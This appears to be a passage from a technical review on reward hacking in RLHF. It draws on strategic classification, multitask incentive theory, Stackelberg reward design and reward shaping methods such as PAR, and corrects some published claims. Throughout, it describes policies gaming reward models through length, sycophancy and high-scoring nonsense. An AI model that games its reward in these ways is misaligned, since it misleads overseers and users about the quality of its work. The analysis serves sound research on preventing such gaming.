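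Srivastava and colleagues repeated their experiment with a weaker judge, Gemma-3-27B, and CROME's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6. They suggest that the remaining lead comes from the causal method and not just from the judge's knowledge. That is plausible, but the comparison also implies that about half the benefit depended on the better judge. It does not test for shared errors, because both judges are Google language models and may well make the same mistakes. A more direct test would be to give the judge a known error and measure how much of it the reward model learns.

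### Exploits as experiments

Research on strategic regression, the version of strategic classification in which the rule gives a numerical score, offers another source of causal knowledge. People change their features in response to a rule, so each rule acts as an intervention whose effect on the outcome the designer can observe. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) uses this to avoid the hardness result of Miller and colleagues by having the decision-maker try a sequence of rules.

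In *Gaming Helps!* (2020), Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues show that a designer who keeps refitting a simple linear rule can identify the features that truly affect the outcome, and that people end up putting their effort into those features. Suppose the admissions office rewards book counts for a year, and school results do not change. The next year it rewards reading time, and results improve. The office has learned which feature matters because families responded to its rules.

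Hidden differences between people complicate this, because children who read more may also have more help at home. In *Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2021), Harris, Ngo and colleagues treat the rule itself as an instrument, something that changes a feature but has no other route to the outcome. Let *x* be hours of reading, *u* everything else about the home, and *y* = *ax* + *u* the child's result. If the office sets the reward per hour, *w*, without regard to *u*, then *w* and *u* are uncorrelated and

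$$a = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, y)}{\text{Cov}(w, x)}$$

For example, if a higher reward raises average reading from three hours a week to five and average results from 60 to 64, each hour adds two points. Comparing families under a single rule might suggest five points an hour, because that estimate would include the effects of the extra help.

A designer could treat policies in the same way by training several from the same base policy, against reward models that weight particular features differently, and then having people judge the responses. Suppose extra weight on length adds 100 words to the average answer and leaves quality unchanged, while extra weight on citations adds 50 words and two citations and raises quality by 0.4 points. If nothing else changed, the added words had no effect on quality and each citation raised it by 0.2 points.

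The condition that nothing else changed is hard to meet. A policy rewarded for length may also add lists, caveats and repetition, and a single comparison measures the combined effect of all these changes. To separate the effects of several features, the designer needs at least as many reward models as features, and each must shift the mixture of features in a different way. Training runs also differ by chance, so the designer would need to repeat them. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, one reinforcement learning run on the maths problems took 26 hours on eight GPUs. Best-of-*n* selection with different reward models takes less compute, but it can reveal only exploits that the base policy already produces.

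*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (Fokoué, 2026) suggests a simpler instrument, which is to randomly assign templates that fix a response's format independently of its content. But raters can see the format, and if they like it, the template affects their ratings directly. Randomizing templates could measure how much format sways raters, but it would not isolate the value of the content.

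Nobody has to think of a policy's exploits beforehand, which is an advantage over a judge's list of causal attributes. Training finds features that the reward model overvalues, and comparing responses from before and after training shows which features have become more common. The method of Beigi and colleagues already does much of this, but it needs known examples to tell exploits from improvements. Fresh quality labels could replace those examples. If a feature has become more common and answers with more of it are no better, the policy is gaming the reward model.

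Those labels have to come from outside the reward model and from a more careful process than the one that produced its training data. If hurried raters prefer long answers, asking them again would show that length raises ratings, which the designer already knew. People who check the claims and citations, or test whether the advice works, would measure something closer to true quality.

The number of labels need not be large. If people make 400 independent comparisons between answers that differ mainly in one suspect feature, a 55% preference for one side is two standard errors from an even split. Checking ten features this way would take 4,000 comparisons, about 6% of the nearly 65,000 that Stiennon and colleagues collected to train their summarizing policies, although each careful check would take more effort than a quick choice.

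The answers hold only for the range the policies explored. Extra length, for example, can help up to a point, so the designer would need to label responses from several stages of training to find where a feature stops helping.

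## What happens to qualities the reward model does not measure?

A reward model can weigh length and citations correctly but give no weight to another quality, such as admitting uncertainty. Economists have long studied this kind of omission, because employers can rarely measure everything they want from their workers.

### Paying teachers for test scores

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Critics expected them to neglect what the tests did not measure, such as curiosity and creative thinking, and preferred a fixed wage.

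In the model, a teacher divides effort between basic skills, which the tests measure, and higher-order thinking, which they do not. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. If the tests are free of error, the best bonus per unit of basic teaching is

$$\alpha = B_1 - s\,B_2$$

*B*₁ is what the school gains from a little more basic teaching, and *B*₂ is what it gains from a little more higher-order teaching. The number *s* is how much higher-order teaching the teacher gives up for each extra unit of basic teaching. If *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1 and *s* is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. Errors in the tests lower the best bonus further, because part of the teacher's pay then depends on luck. If teaching the basics makes higher-order teaching easier, *s* is negative and the bonus should exceed *B*₁.

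The result is starker when effort moves freely between tasks. Suppose a homeowner can pay a builder extra for finishing on time but cannot measure attention to detail. Any bonus for speed leads the builder to put all their effort into speed. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no attention to detail is worthless, and that without a bonus people willingly do a certain amount of work and divide it as the client prefers. They prove that the best contract is then a fixed fee with no bonus.

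A base policy has useful qualities before reinforcement learning begins, a little like a builder who does good work for a fixed fee. If the reward model doesn't measure an essential quality, light optimization may be better than heavy optimization, even if the reward model measures everything else perfectly.

### Rewarding study when only the marks are visible

An unobservable activity may still be worth an agent's effort if it improves several things that the evaluator can observe. This idea is central to *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018). In their classroom example, a teacher sees a student's test and homework marks but not how the student earned them. The student has a fixed number of hours to divide between studying, cheating on the test and copying homework.

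Suppose a student's grade is a weighted average of a test mark and a homework mark, which both rise in proportion to effort. An hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test mark only, and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework mark only. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade most per hour. If the two marks count equally, study adds 2 points an hour to the grade, while cheating and copying each add 1.5. Study raises the grade most as long as the test counts for between one third and two thirds of it.

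If an hour of study added only 1 point to each mark, no choice of weights would get the student to study. The student could earn the same marks with twenty minutes of cheating and twenty of copying, then use the other twenty minutes to raise them further.

Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this comparison into a general test. For any activity, they find the least time a person could spend, on any mix of activities, and still do at least as well on every feature as with one hour of that activity. If it is less than an hour, no rule that rewards better features can induce the activity. If it is a full hour, some weighted sum of the features can. So if no weighted sum can induce an activity, a more complicated rule of this kind can't either.

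The calculation of least effort also gives the weights. It is a linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. Every linear program has a companion problem, called its dual, which here assigns a value to each feature. When no mix can replace the activity for less effort, these values make an hour of the activity worth at least as much as an hour of any other. Returns to effort never increase in the model, so a student who can't gain by shifting a few minutes can't gain by shifting several hours either.

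A designer who cannot see whether a policy checks its facts could use the same approach and reward both accuracy and well-supported citations. This would encourage checking if it takes less effort to improve both by actually checking than to fake each one.

Adding a measure can also backfire. Suppose each unit of effort spent on fact-checking adds 3 points to an accuracy score, each unit spent on clear writing adds 3 to a clarity score, and each unit spent on a confident tone adds 2 to both. If the reward is only one of the scores, the good activity that raises that score earns the most. If the reward is the average of the two, a confident tone earns 2 points per unit of effort and the good activities earn 1.5. Kleinberg and Raghavan use this structure to prove that finding a rule that induces as many desirable activities as possible is NP-hard.

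In earlier work, the evaluator knows exactly how effort turns into features, and agents always want a higher score. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends the approach to classifiers, where agents work only until they are likely enough to pass and may not fully understand the classification rule.

### The multitask model applied to AI

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the multitask model to AI training. They start from five axioms: quality has several dimensions, evaluation covers only some of them, the policy responds to evaluation, its resources are finite, and combining tools creates new dimensions of quality. They conclude that the policy neglects unmeasured qualities in equilibrium, and that developers cannot prevent this by patching flaws one at a time.

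The proof also needs an assumption about behaviour, which is that the policy acts as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of the qualities. The effective weight on quality *i* is

$$\tilde w_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if the reward model measures it} \\ (1-\lambda)\,w_i & \text{if it does not} \end{cases}$$

Here *w*ᵢ is the quality's value to the designer and *r*ᵢ is its weight in the reward. The alignment gap λ, between 0 and 1, is how much the reward, rather than goals the policy shares with the designer, drives behaviour.

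Suppose the designer values two qualities equally, so both true weights are 1. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and total effort is 1. The reward model measures only the first quality, with a reward weight of 1, and λ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1 and 0.5, so the policy maximizes

$$\sqrt{e_1} + 0.5\sqrt{e_2} \qquad \text{with } e_1 + e_2 = 1$$

At the best split, moving a little effort from one quality to the other makes no difference. This happens when √*e*₁ is twice √*e*₂, so the first quality gets four times as much effort. The policy puts 0.8 into the measured quality and 0.2 into the other, whereas the designer would want 0.5 in each. Total quality is therefore 1.34 instead of 1.41.

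Wang and Huang prove that every unmeasured quality gets less effort than it should, as long as both the ideal split and the policy's split give every quality some effort. Total effort is fixed, and unmeasured qualities have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight, so effort moves from them to the measured qualities.

### What the distortion index can predict

Wang and Huang call the ratio of effective weight to true weight the distortion index. In the example, it is 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the unmeasured one. They state that when effort produces results in the same way for all qualities, a measured quality with an index above 1 gets too much effort and one with an index below 1 gets too little.

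The paper's interpretation of the index is wrong. If the reward weight in the example drops from 1 to 0.9, the index for the measured quality falls to 0.95. Under the paper's interpretation, this would mean under-investment, but the policy's effort on that quality is 0.78, above the ideal of 0.5. Even with a reward weight of 0.1, which gives an index of 0.55, effort is still slightly above the ideal.

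A quality with an index above 1 can also get less than its ideal share of effort. For example, if three equally valued qualities have indices of 2, 1.1 and 0.5, the second gets only 22% of the effort, when its ideal share is a third.

Doubling every effective weight leaves the split unchanged, so an index is meaningful only relative to the others. The threshold between too much effort and too little lies between the lowest and highest indices. In the example with a reward weight of 0.9, the threshold is about 0.76.

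The ranking is still useful because, among measured qualities, it depends only on the ratio of reward weight to true value, so a designer can work it out without knowing λ. Wang and Huang apply the ranking to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. If raters struggle to tell a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one, the reward overweights user satisfaction relative to accuracy, and the policy will favour satisfaction. A designer could find the reward weights by editing one quality of a response at a time and seeing how the score changes.

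### Do more tools mean more distortion?

Wang and Huang argue that the problem grows as policies gain tools such as web search or a code editor. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If a fifth of all pairs interact, 10 tools create 19 qualities and 100 tools create 1,090. A team that can check three qualities per tool could check all of them with 10 tools but only 28% with 100. More generally, the share of qualities checked falls towards zero unless the evaluation budget grows at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

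They then claim that distortion must grow as coverage falls, and cite their earlier proof. But that proof shows only that some distortion exists, and the model contains counterexamples. In one, a single measured quality has a reward weight of 1, λ stays at 0.5, and the number of unmeasured qualities of equal value grows. The policy loses 5.1% of the best achievable quality when there are two qualities in total, 3.5% when there are ten, and 0.5% when there are a hundred. Effort on the measured quality has diminishing returns, so that quality can draw only a limited amount of effort away from the others.

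Tools may still make gaming worse by giving a policy more ways to raise its score, but that danger doesn't depend on the share of qualities the designer checks.

If a reward model's single overall score were the sum of all the qualities, weighted by their true values, maximizing it would produce the ideal split under Wang and Huang's formula. This counts against their argument that a single score covers only one dimension, however much of the response the model reads. The number of scores matters less than whether each quality affects them by the right amount.

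### Does training divide up a fixed budget?

Training changes what a policy can do, so it may improve several qualities at once, although the policy still faces limits. A 200-word answer has room for only so many caveats, and a policy with a cap on reasoning must choose what to check. Wang and Huang accept that effort on a measured quality can also improve a related unmeasured one, but they still expect some under-investment in unmeasured qualities.

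The KL-penalized best response reweights responses by their scores and has no effort budget. If the score reflects only the measured quality, the probabilities of responses with equal scores change by the same factor, so the unmeasured quality stays as common among them as it was before.

Suppose the reward model scores only thoroughness, and half of the base policy's answers are thorough. If 40% of the thorough answers and 80% of the others admit uncertainty where they should, the overall rate is 60%. Training that makes nearly every answer thorough lowers that rate to about 40%. If the two percentages were swapped, the rate would rise to about 80%, and if they were equal, it would not change. In the multitask model with λ at 1, effort on the unmeasured quality falls to zero in all three cases.

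*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar way to predict how behaviours change under GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. A behaviour's predicted growth is proportional to its frequency times its average reward advantage. The developers found that this product predicted changes more accurately than the behaviour's frequency before reinforcement learning did.

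An experiment on a multilingual model also fits poorly with the idea of a fixed effort budget. In *Outside the Purview of the Reward*, Raj, Malik and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for mathematics, structured outputs, tool use and multiple-choice questions, then tested it on an unrewarded task, answering questions with a short extract from a given passage. Its score for word overlap with the correct answer rose from 67 to 79 in English but fell from 37 to 17 in Indian languages. If the rewarded tasks had only taken effort away from everything else, both scores should have fallen. Raj and colleagues suggest that the mostly English training helped related skills in English, but they compared single training runs and did not test this explanation.

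Their later results show that a quality can decline even when it is visible to the reward model. They trained another version of the model, which scored 50 on the same task in Indian languages, against a learned judge that took the whole answer as input. After 20 steps, the model's score on the task had fallen to 18. The judge may have scored fuller answers higher than short extracts, though the researchers did not measure this.

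In the multitask model, putting more reward weight on a quality always increases the effort spent on it. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case where the opposite happened. When a policy was trained to turn written process descriptions into formal models, a reward that gave 60% of its weight to correct syntax produced a syntax score of 0.66, compared with 0.93 for a reward without such weighting. The policy had settled on similar, low-quality outputs whatever the description. The multitask model leaves out this kind of failure because it describes how effort is divided at equilibrium, and here training got stuck before it reached the best response.

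### How large is the loss?

Even where the multitask model applies, the inevitable distortion can be small. The table covers several values of the alignment gap in the example with two qualities and a reward weight of 1.

| Alignment gap λ | Effort on the unmeasured quality | Total quality | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 1.41 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.34 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.09 | 23% |
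| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 29% |

These losses are relative to the best use of the same effort, not to the policy before training. If training made the policy's effort 2.5 times as productive, spending a fifth of it on the unmeasured quality would achieve as much there as the original even split did, and total quality would be much higher.

The loss in the example cannot exceed 29%, partly because the neglected quality can't fall below zero. Many real qualities have no such floor. An answer that omits a dangerous drug interaction could kill someone, which is a far greater loss than the lack of a friendly tone.

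*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an agent that optimizes only some of the attributes people care about, when all the attributes compete for the same resources. If the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its minimum. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large if two conditions hold. Pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one missing attribute must be able to fall far enough.

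*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model and gives conditions under which an agent's objective can include all the right attributes and still be catastrophic, meaning that its best outcome is the worst one for people.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that the problem disappears if the agent keeps every attribute missing from its objective at its starting level and the objective scores the remaining attributes correctly. Any increase in the objective is then a real improvement. This is hard to arrange when nobody can list the missing attributes. A KL penalty is a cruder substitute because it limits how far the policy moves overall but does not protect any particular quality.

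## Should the designer shape the reward in anticipation of the policy?

A designer who can predict the policy's response can pick the reward that leads to the best policy, even if that reward describes people's preferences less accurately than the one that best fits their choices. Similarly, an admissions office that wants to admit everyone above 50 might publish a cutoff of 70 because it expects applicants to inflate their scores.

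### Who moves first?

Research on RLHF uses "Stackelberg game" for three different pairings. In the first, the reward model leads and the policy responds, as applicants respond to a classifier. In the second, the policy leads and the reward model responds, which resembles refitting the reward model to the policy's latest outputs. In the third, one policy leads and another responds. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this sequential play with games in which both sides move simultaneously.

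*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) studies a game between two policies. The first learns to write responses that are hard to improve on, and the second reads each response and learns to write one that people should prefer. With a KL penalty on each policy for moving away from its own starting point, the game has exactly one solution.

This arrangement helps when preferences form a cycle. Suppose a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No set of scores can represent this, and a fitted reward model's ranking will depend on which pairs the raters happened to see. The second policy doesn't need an overall ranking, because it only has to find an answer that beats the one it is shown. In experiments with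 models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, its answers consistently beat those of policies trained by RLHF.

Both policies still train against a learned model of preferences, so they can exploit its errors. Neither player chooses that model, so the game can't be used to work out how to design a reward. That would require a game in which the leader chooses the reward.

### A problem inside a problem

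Let *u*(*y*) be the value of response *y* to the user. The leader's problem is

$$\max_r\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_r}[u(y)] \qquad \text{where } \pi_r = \arg\max_\pi \big\{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\big\}$$

Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because evaluating any choice of reward requires solving a second optimization problem, the training of the policy.

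*PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) was among the first papers to put RLHF in this form. Its designer wants the reward model to agree with human preferences about the resulting policy's behaviour. The usual procedure fits a reward model to a stored set of comparisons and does not account for how a different reward would have led to different behaviour for people to compare.

To improve the reward by gradient descent, the designer needs to know how the trained policy would change if the reward changed slightly. In the Kenyan lending model, paying one unit more per text produced 1/*k* extra texts, where *k* measured how hard texting was to change. A policy has many parameters, so the division by *k* becomes multiplication by the inverse of a matrix:

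$$\frac{d\theta^*}{d\nu} = -\,V_{\nu\theta}\,V_{\theta\theta}^{-1}$$

Here ν stands for the reward model's parameters, θ\* for the parameters of the best policy and *V* for the policy's training objective. The subscripts mark second derivatives. The matrix *V*<sub>θθ</sub>, called the Hessian, has one row and one column for each parameter of the policy, so a policy with 8 billion parameters has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries.

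Strategic classification with neural networks has the same structure. *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical* (Geary, Gao and Gouk, 2026) calculates how an applicant's best response shifts when the classifier changes. This calculation also requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives, but the matrix covers only one applicant's features and two constraints, so it is far smaller than one covering every parameter of a language model.

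Chakraborty and colleagues prove that their algorithm approaches a reward that small changes no longer improve, at a rate proportional to one over the number of rounds. This reward may not be the best overall. The proof assumes that each reward has a single best policy and that the algorithm can compute the derivatives exactly.

The experiments used simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. A program that had access to the true reward supplied the preferences, with some deliberate mistakes to imitate people. The method needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier ones, and after 500,000 steps its robot opened the door while one trained with a competing method got stuck. These policies are far smaller than a language model.

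### Exaggerating what the user wants

Wang and colleagues' *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* sets up the Stackelberg game and avoids the Hessian by using the exact formula for the KL-penalized best response.

Their motivating example has two possible answers to a political question. The base policy gives a left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2, and β is 1. If the designer uses these values as the reward, the policy gives the neutral answer 23% of the time, and the user's average value is 1.23. If the designer instead sets the reward to 0 for the left-leaning answer and 3 for the neutral one, the policy gives the neutral answer 69% of the time, and the average value rises to 1.69.

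The honest reward does worse because the KL penalty holds the policy close to a base policy that the user dislikes. Exaggerating the difference partly cancels the penalty, but it also moves the policy further from the base policy, raising the KL divergence from 0.07 to 1.0. With only two answers, the designer could get the same result by keeping the honest reward and cutting β to a third of its value.

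Exaggeration needs a limit, or the best reward for the neutral answer would be infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a cap *B*. Under the best-response formula, raising the reward for a response *y* slightly changes the user's average value at the rate

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\beta}\,\big[u(y) - \bar u\big]$$

where *ū* is the average value under the current policy. If a response is worth more than the average, raising its reward always helps, so the designer should raise it all the way to *B*. If it is worth less, the designer should lower its reward to 0. The best reward therefore has only two levels, apart from responses worth exactly the average, whose reward makes no difference. The dividing line *m* is the average value that the trained policy goes on to deliver.

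This is circular, since the policy depends on *m* and *m* depends on the policy, but there is a quick way to solve it. For a trial value of *m*, define

$$F(m) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[w(y)\,(u(y) - m)\big], \qquad w(y) = \begin{cases} e^{B/\beta} & \text{if } u(y) \ge m \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weight *w* is the factor by which the reward multiplies each response's probability before rescaling. *F* falls steadily as *m* rises and is zero at the right threshold. The algorithm estimates *F* by scoring a sample of responses from the base policy, then repeatedly halves the range in which the zero must lie. In the political example with *B* = 3, it would arrive at 1.69.

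With more than two responses, the threshold rule can give the same reward to every response above the threshold, which lowering β cannot do. This matters when the base policy rarely produces the user's favourite. In an example with five responses, rewarding only the favourite gave the user an average value of 1.06, while rewarding several good responses equally gave 1.39, because the base policy was more likely to produce one of them.

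A sharp threshold also makes the reward jump when a score changes slightly. For practical use, Wang and colleagues replace it with a smooth curve that runs from 0 to *B* and is steepest at *m*.

### What the experiments measured

Wang and colleagues tested this curve on methods that steer a model during generation, without retraining it. One method scores each likely next token with the reward model, and another trains a network to predict the finished response's score. They used two 8-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, and two sets of prompts.

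In all six comparisons, the shaped reward produced responses that scored 0.10 to 0.32 points higher on average than those produced with the ordinary reward. In the comparison with the largest gain, the average score was 1.62 for the base policy, 2.97 with the ordinary reward, and 3.29 with the shaped reward. For the method that scores tokens, finding the threshold added about 0.03 seconds to a response that took 14 seconds to write.

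The same reward model guided the writing and produced these scores, so they show that the method maximizes the score well, but not whether the responses are better. When a different reward model scored the responses, the shaped reward still did better in three tests. The smallest gain was 0.06 points, with two reward models that disagreed on 40% of pairs.

GPT-4, acting as a judge, rated the shaped responses at least as good as the ordinary ones in 67% of comparisons, including ties. The ordinary responses won the other 33%, so if more than 34% of comparisons were ties, the ordinary responses won more often than the shaped ones.

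In another test, Wang and colleagues strengthened the ordinary reward. The average score rose, but the share of responses that GPT-4 rated at least as good as the base policy's fell below 40%. Capping the reward for each token at 2 prevented this decline. The cap *B* is the part of the method that guards against gaming. The theory doesn't determine its value, but it does imply that a policy that responds optimally to rewards between 0 and *B* can't move further from the base policy than a KL divergence of *B*/β.

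### Why bounded rewards help

Wang and colleagues took the idea of a cap from Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, who recommend a reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares each response with one from the base policy and uses

$$r_{\text{shaped}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

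This is the Bradley-Terry probability that a rater would prefer the new response to the reference response. A response that scores three points above the reference receives 0.95. Raising that margin to ten points adds less than 0.05, so the policy gains little from extreme scores.

Fu and colleagues give two reasons for this shape. A reward model is most open to exploitation at high scores, so the reward should grow slowly there. Large rewards also disrupt proximal policy optimization, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict the reward a response will earn. If rewards vary widely, the critic predicts badly and the policy's updates become erratic. They prove that bounded rewards limit this variation, but the limit is loose. With their experimental settings, it allows a variance of a million for rewards below 1.

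The experimental results are much stronger. Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model for one pass through the data under each of nine treatments of the reward. An AI judge compared each resulting policy with the base policy, adjusting for length.

| Treatment of the reward | Win rate against base policy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Clipped to within one standard deviation of the running average | 0% | 3,096 |
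| Average of five reward models' parameters | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the lowest and highest scores so far | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The failure of clipping shows that a limit alone isn't enough. One likely reason is that the limit depends on the running average, so it rises with the policy's scores. PAR instead measures every response against the base policy, which stays fixed.

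PAR's advantage depended on the model and the algorithm. With the unchanged reward, a larger Gemma model's win rate fell to zero and a Llama model's fell sharply, while PAR kept both stable. A Qwen model trained steadily with either reward. The benefit was smaller under GRPO, which has no critic, so part of the gain probably came from steadier training rather than from preventing exploits. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR did little to improve the best policy reached during training. It mainly kept quality high for longer, so the designer could be less exact about when to stop.

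### A cap in the three-response example

In the earlier example, the reward model scored a wrong answer 0, a correct one 1 and padded nonsense 3. Suppose the designer caps all scores at 1. The correct answer and the nonsense then have equal scores, so the ratio of their probabilities stays as it was in the base policy:

$$\frac{\pi^*(\text{nonsense})}{\pi^*(\text{correct})} = \frac{0.001}{0.499} \times e^{(1-1)/\beta} = \frac{1}{499}$$

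β does not affect this ratio, so the nonsense stays 499 times rarer than the correct answer however weak the penalty becomes. As the penalty approaches zero, the policy gives the correct answer 99.8% of the time.

A cap above the correct answer's score only delays the point at which the nonsense becomes more common than the correct answer. With a cap of 2, the nonsense still scores one point higher, and it becomes more common once 1/β passes 6.2, compared with 3.1 without a cap. A cap below 1 keeps the ratio of nonsense to correct answers at 1/499 but reduces the correct answer's reward relative to the wrong one's.

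| Cap on the score | Correct answers when 1/β is 4 | Correct answers when 1/β is 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 | 98% | 99.8% |
| 1.5 | 97% | 90% |
| 2 | 89% | 14% |
| None | 14% | 0.01% |

PAR has no sharp cap, so it also gives only temporary protection here. Measured against the base policy's usual responses, the wrong answer scores about 0.38 on average, the correct one 0.62 and the nonsense 0.92. The nonsense still scores highest, so strong enough optimization still leads to it. But its lead over the correct answer is now only 1.3 times the correct answer's lead over the wrong one, down from twice. As the penalty weakens, the correct answer's probability therefore peaks at 88% instead of 81%.

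Neither method can rank the correct answer above the nonsense, because both preserve the order of the scores except where they create ties. The cap at 1 works well because the base policy almost never writes nonsense. If the base policy gave nonsense as often as correct answers, the cap would leave them equally common. The designer also has to know that scores above 1 are untrustworthy, and the right cap may differ between prompts.

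### Giving less weight to data that people can manipulate

Economists have studied the same choice for ordinary decision rules, and their best-known result suggests that the designer shouldn't exaggerate. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows that a designer should commit to giving manipulable data less weight than they seem to warrant.

In their model, each person has a natural level *n* of some behaviour, which the designer wants to estimate, and a gaming ability *g*. The designer estimates *n* by multiplying the observed behaviour *x* by a weight *b*. People want a high estimate, so they exaggerate more when the weight is larger:

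$$x = n + b\,g$$

Suppose *n* and *g* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. After removing averages, the estimate is *bn* + *b*²*g*, and its mean squared error is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^4$$

The first term is the error from giving the natural behaviour too little weight, and the second is the error from gaming. A designer who learned from data collected before anyone gamed would choose *b* = 1 and get an error of 1. Ignoring the data and setting *b* = 0 gives the same error.

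A designer could also keep refitting the rule to fresh data until it stopped changing. This happens at a weight of 0.68, where the error is 0.318. That weight is the best fit to the data people produce in response to it, but a weight of 0.59 has a lower error, 0.289. Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 barely worsens the fit to the existing data, because the fit was already the best possible. It also discourages gaming, which makes the new data more informative.

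The designer has to resist correcting the rule afterwards. At a weight of 0.59, a new analysis would yield 0.74, and a designer who switched to that weight would bring the gaming back. Frankel and Kartik give an example with similar numbers and prove the result for linear rules more generally.

As in the Kenyan lending model, gaming does harm only because people differ in their ability to game. Frankel and Kartik also point out that manipulation destroys no information when people with naturally higher levels of a behaviour find it easier to raise them further, because the ranking stays the same.

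### Why one rule sharpens and the other flattens

The two results conflict because they address different problems. Wang and colleagues treat the learned reward as the user's true utility, so a higher score is always a real gain. The only obstacles are a base policy that the user dislikes and a penalty for leaving it, and exaggerating the reward overcomes them. Frankel and Kartik assume that the data become less informative about what the designer wants as people respond to the rule. Giving the data less weight limits this loss.

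The assumption that the learned reward equals the user's utility can fail badly. Suppose a designer applies the threshold rule to the three-response example with the reward model's scores as *u*. When *B*/β is just under 5.5, the threshold is slightly below 1, so the correct answer and the nonsense both receive the full reward, and the policy gives the correct answer 99% of the time. When *B*/β is just over 5.5, the threshold rises above 1, so only the nonsense receives the reward, and the policy gives the correct answer 40% of the time. The average learned score is about 1 in both cases, so a designer who watched only that score would see no change.

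Frankel and Kartik's advice to flatten the score is more useful for single features than for the whole reward. If the designer multiplies the entire reward by 0.6, the best response is the same as if β had been divided by 0.6, so this amounts to a heavier KL penalty. A reward model could instead give length less weight than would best predict past choices, just as the strategy-robust rules in Kenya gave less weight to texts.

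The two settings also differ in how information gets lost. When people game a rule, a given score comes to mean something else. But the KL-penalized best response treats all responses to a prompt with the same score alike, so among those that score 3, for example, the proportion of good ones is the same after training as before. Training changes how often the policy reaches each score, and it can make a once very rare score the usual one.

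A designer who knew the average true quality of the base policy's responses at each score could therefore use it as *u* in the threshold rule. In the three-response example, the average quality is 0 at a score of 0, 1 at a score of 1, and 0 at a score of 3. The rule would then reward only the correct answer, which no cap can do. To learn the average quality at high scores, the designer could sample 10,000 responses from the base policy and ask people to check the highest-scoring ones, about ten of which would be nonsense.

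Real training only approximates the formula. Similar responses share parameters, so training may lead to high-scoring responses unlike any that people checked, and the labels would then be a poor guide.

There is a case, then, for exaggerating score differences where the designer has evidence that higher scores mean better responses. Elsewhere, the reward should be flat. PAR has roughly this shape, since it is steep near the base policy's own scores and almost flat far above them.

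### When the designer misjudges the cost

To anticipate a response, the designer must know its cost. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) prove that any mistake about the cost can be serious when the designer uses a linear classifier and can deploy only once. For any two different cost functions of the kind they study, they construct a population in which each cost function has a perfect classifier, but a classifier that is perfect under one gets half its decisions wrong under the other.

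The construction uses the worst population for the designer's particular mistake, so it is not a typical case. But Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld also find that small errors in the assumed cost can do great harm when there are two groups whose features follow bell curves around different averages, especially if there are many features. The damage comes mostly from features that are very easy to change, because people can move so far along them that a slight error in the assumed cost causes a large error in the predicted response.

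They propose listing the costs that seem plausible and choosing the classifier with the best worst-case result across the list, and they give algorithms that approach this classifier. The training penalty involves the largest change in score that a person could achieve at an acceptable cost, which is greatest when a classifier puts heavy weight on features that are easy to change. The resulting advice is much like Frankel and Kartik's, but the reason is uncertainty about people's costs rather than differences between people. A longer list gives more protection but usually a worse guarantee, so the designer should include only realistic costs.

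The designer of a reward model sets β but may still misjudge how far the policy will move, since that also depends on the length of training. Suppose the designer in the three-response example knows only that the policy will end up between the best responses for 1/β = 4 and 1/β = 8. With a cap of 2, 89% of answers are correct at one end of this range but only 14% at the other. A cap of 1.5 guarantees at least 90% across the range, and a cap of 0.5 guarantees at least 88%. A cap of 1 guarantees at least 98% and is the best of these four caps at both ends.

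## Does retraining the reward model on the policy's outputs end the gaming?

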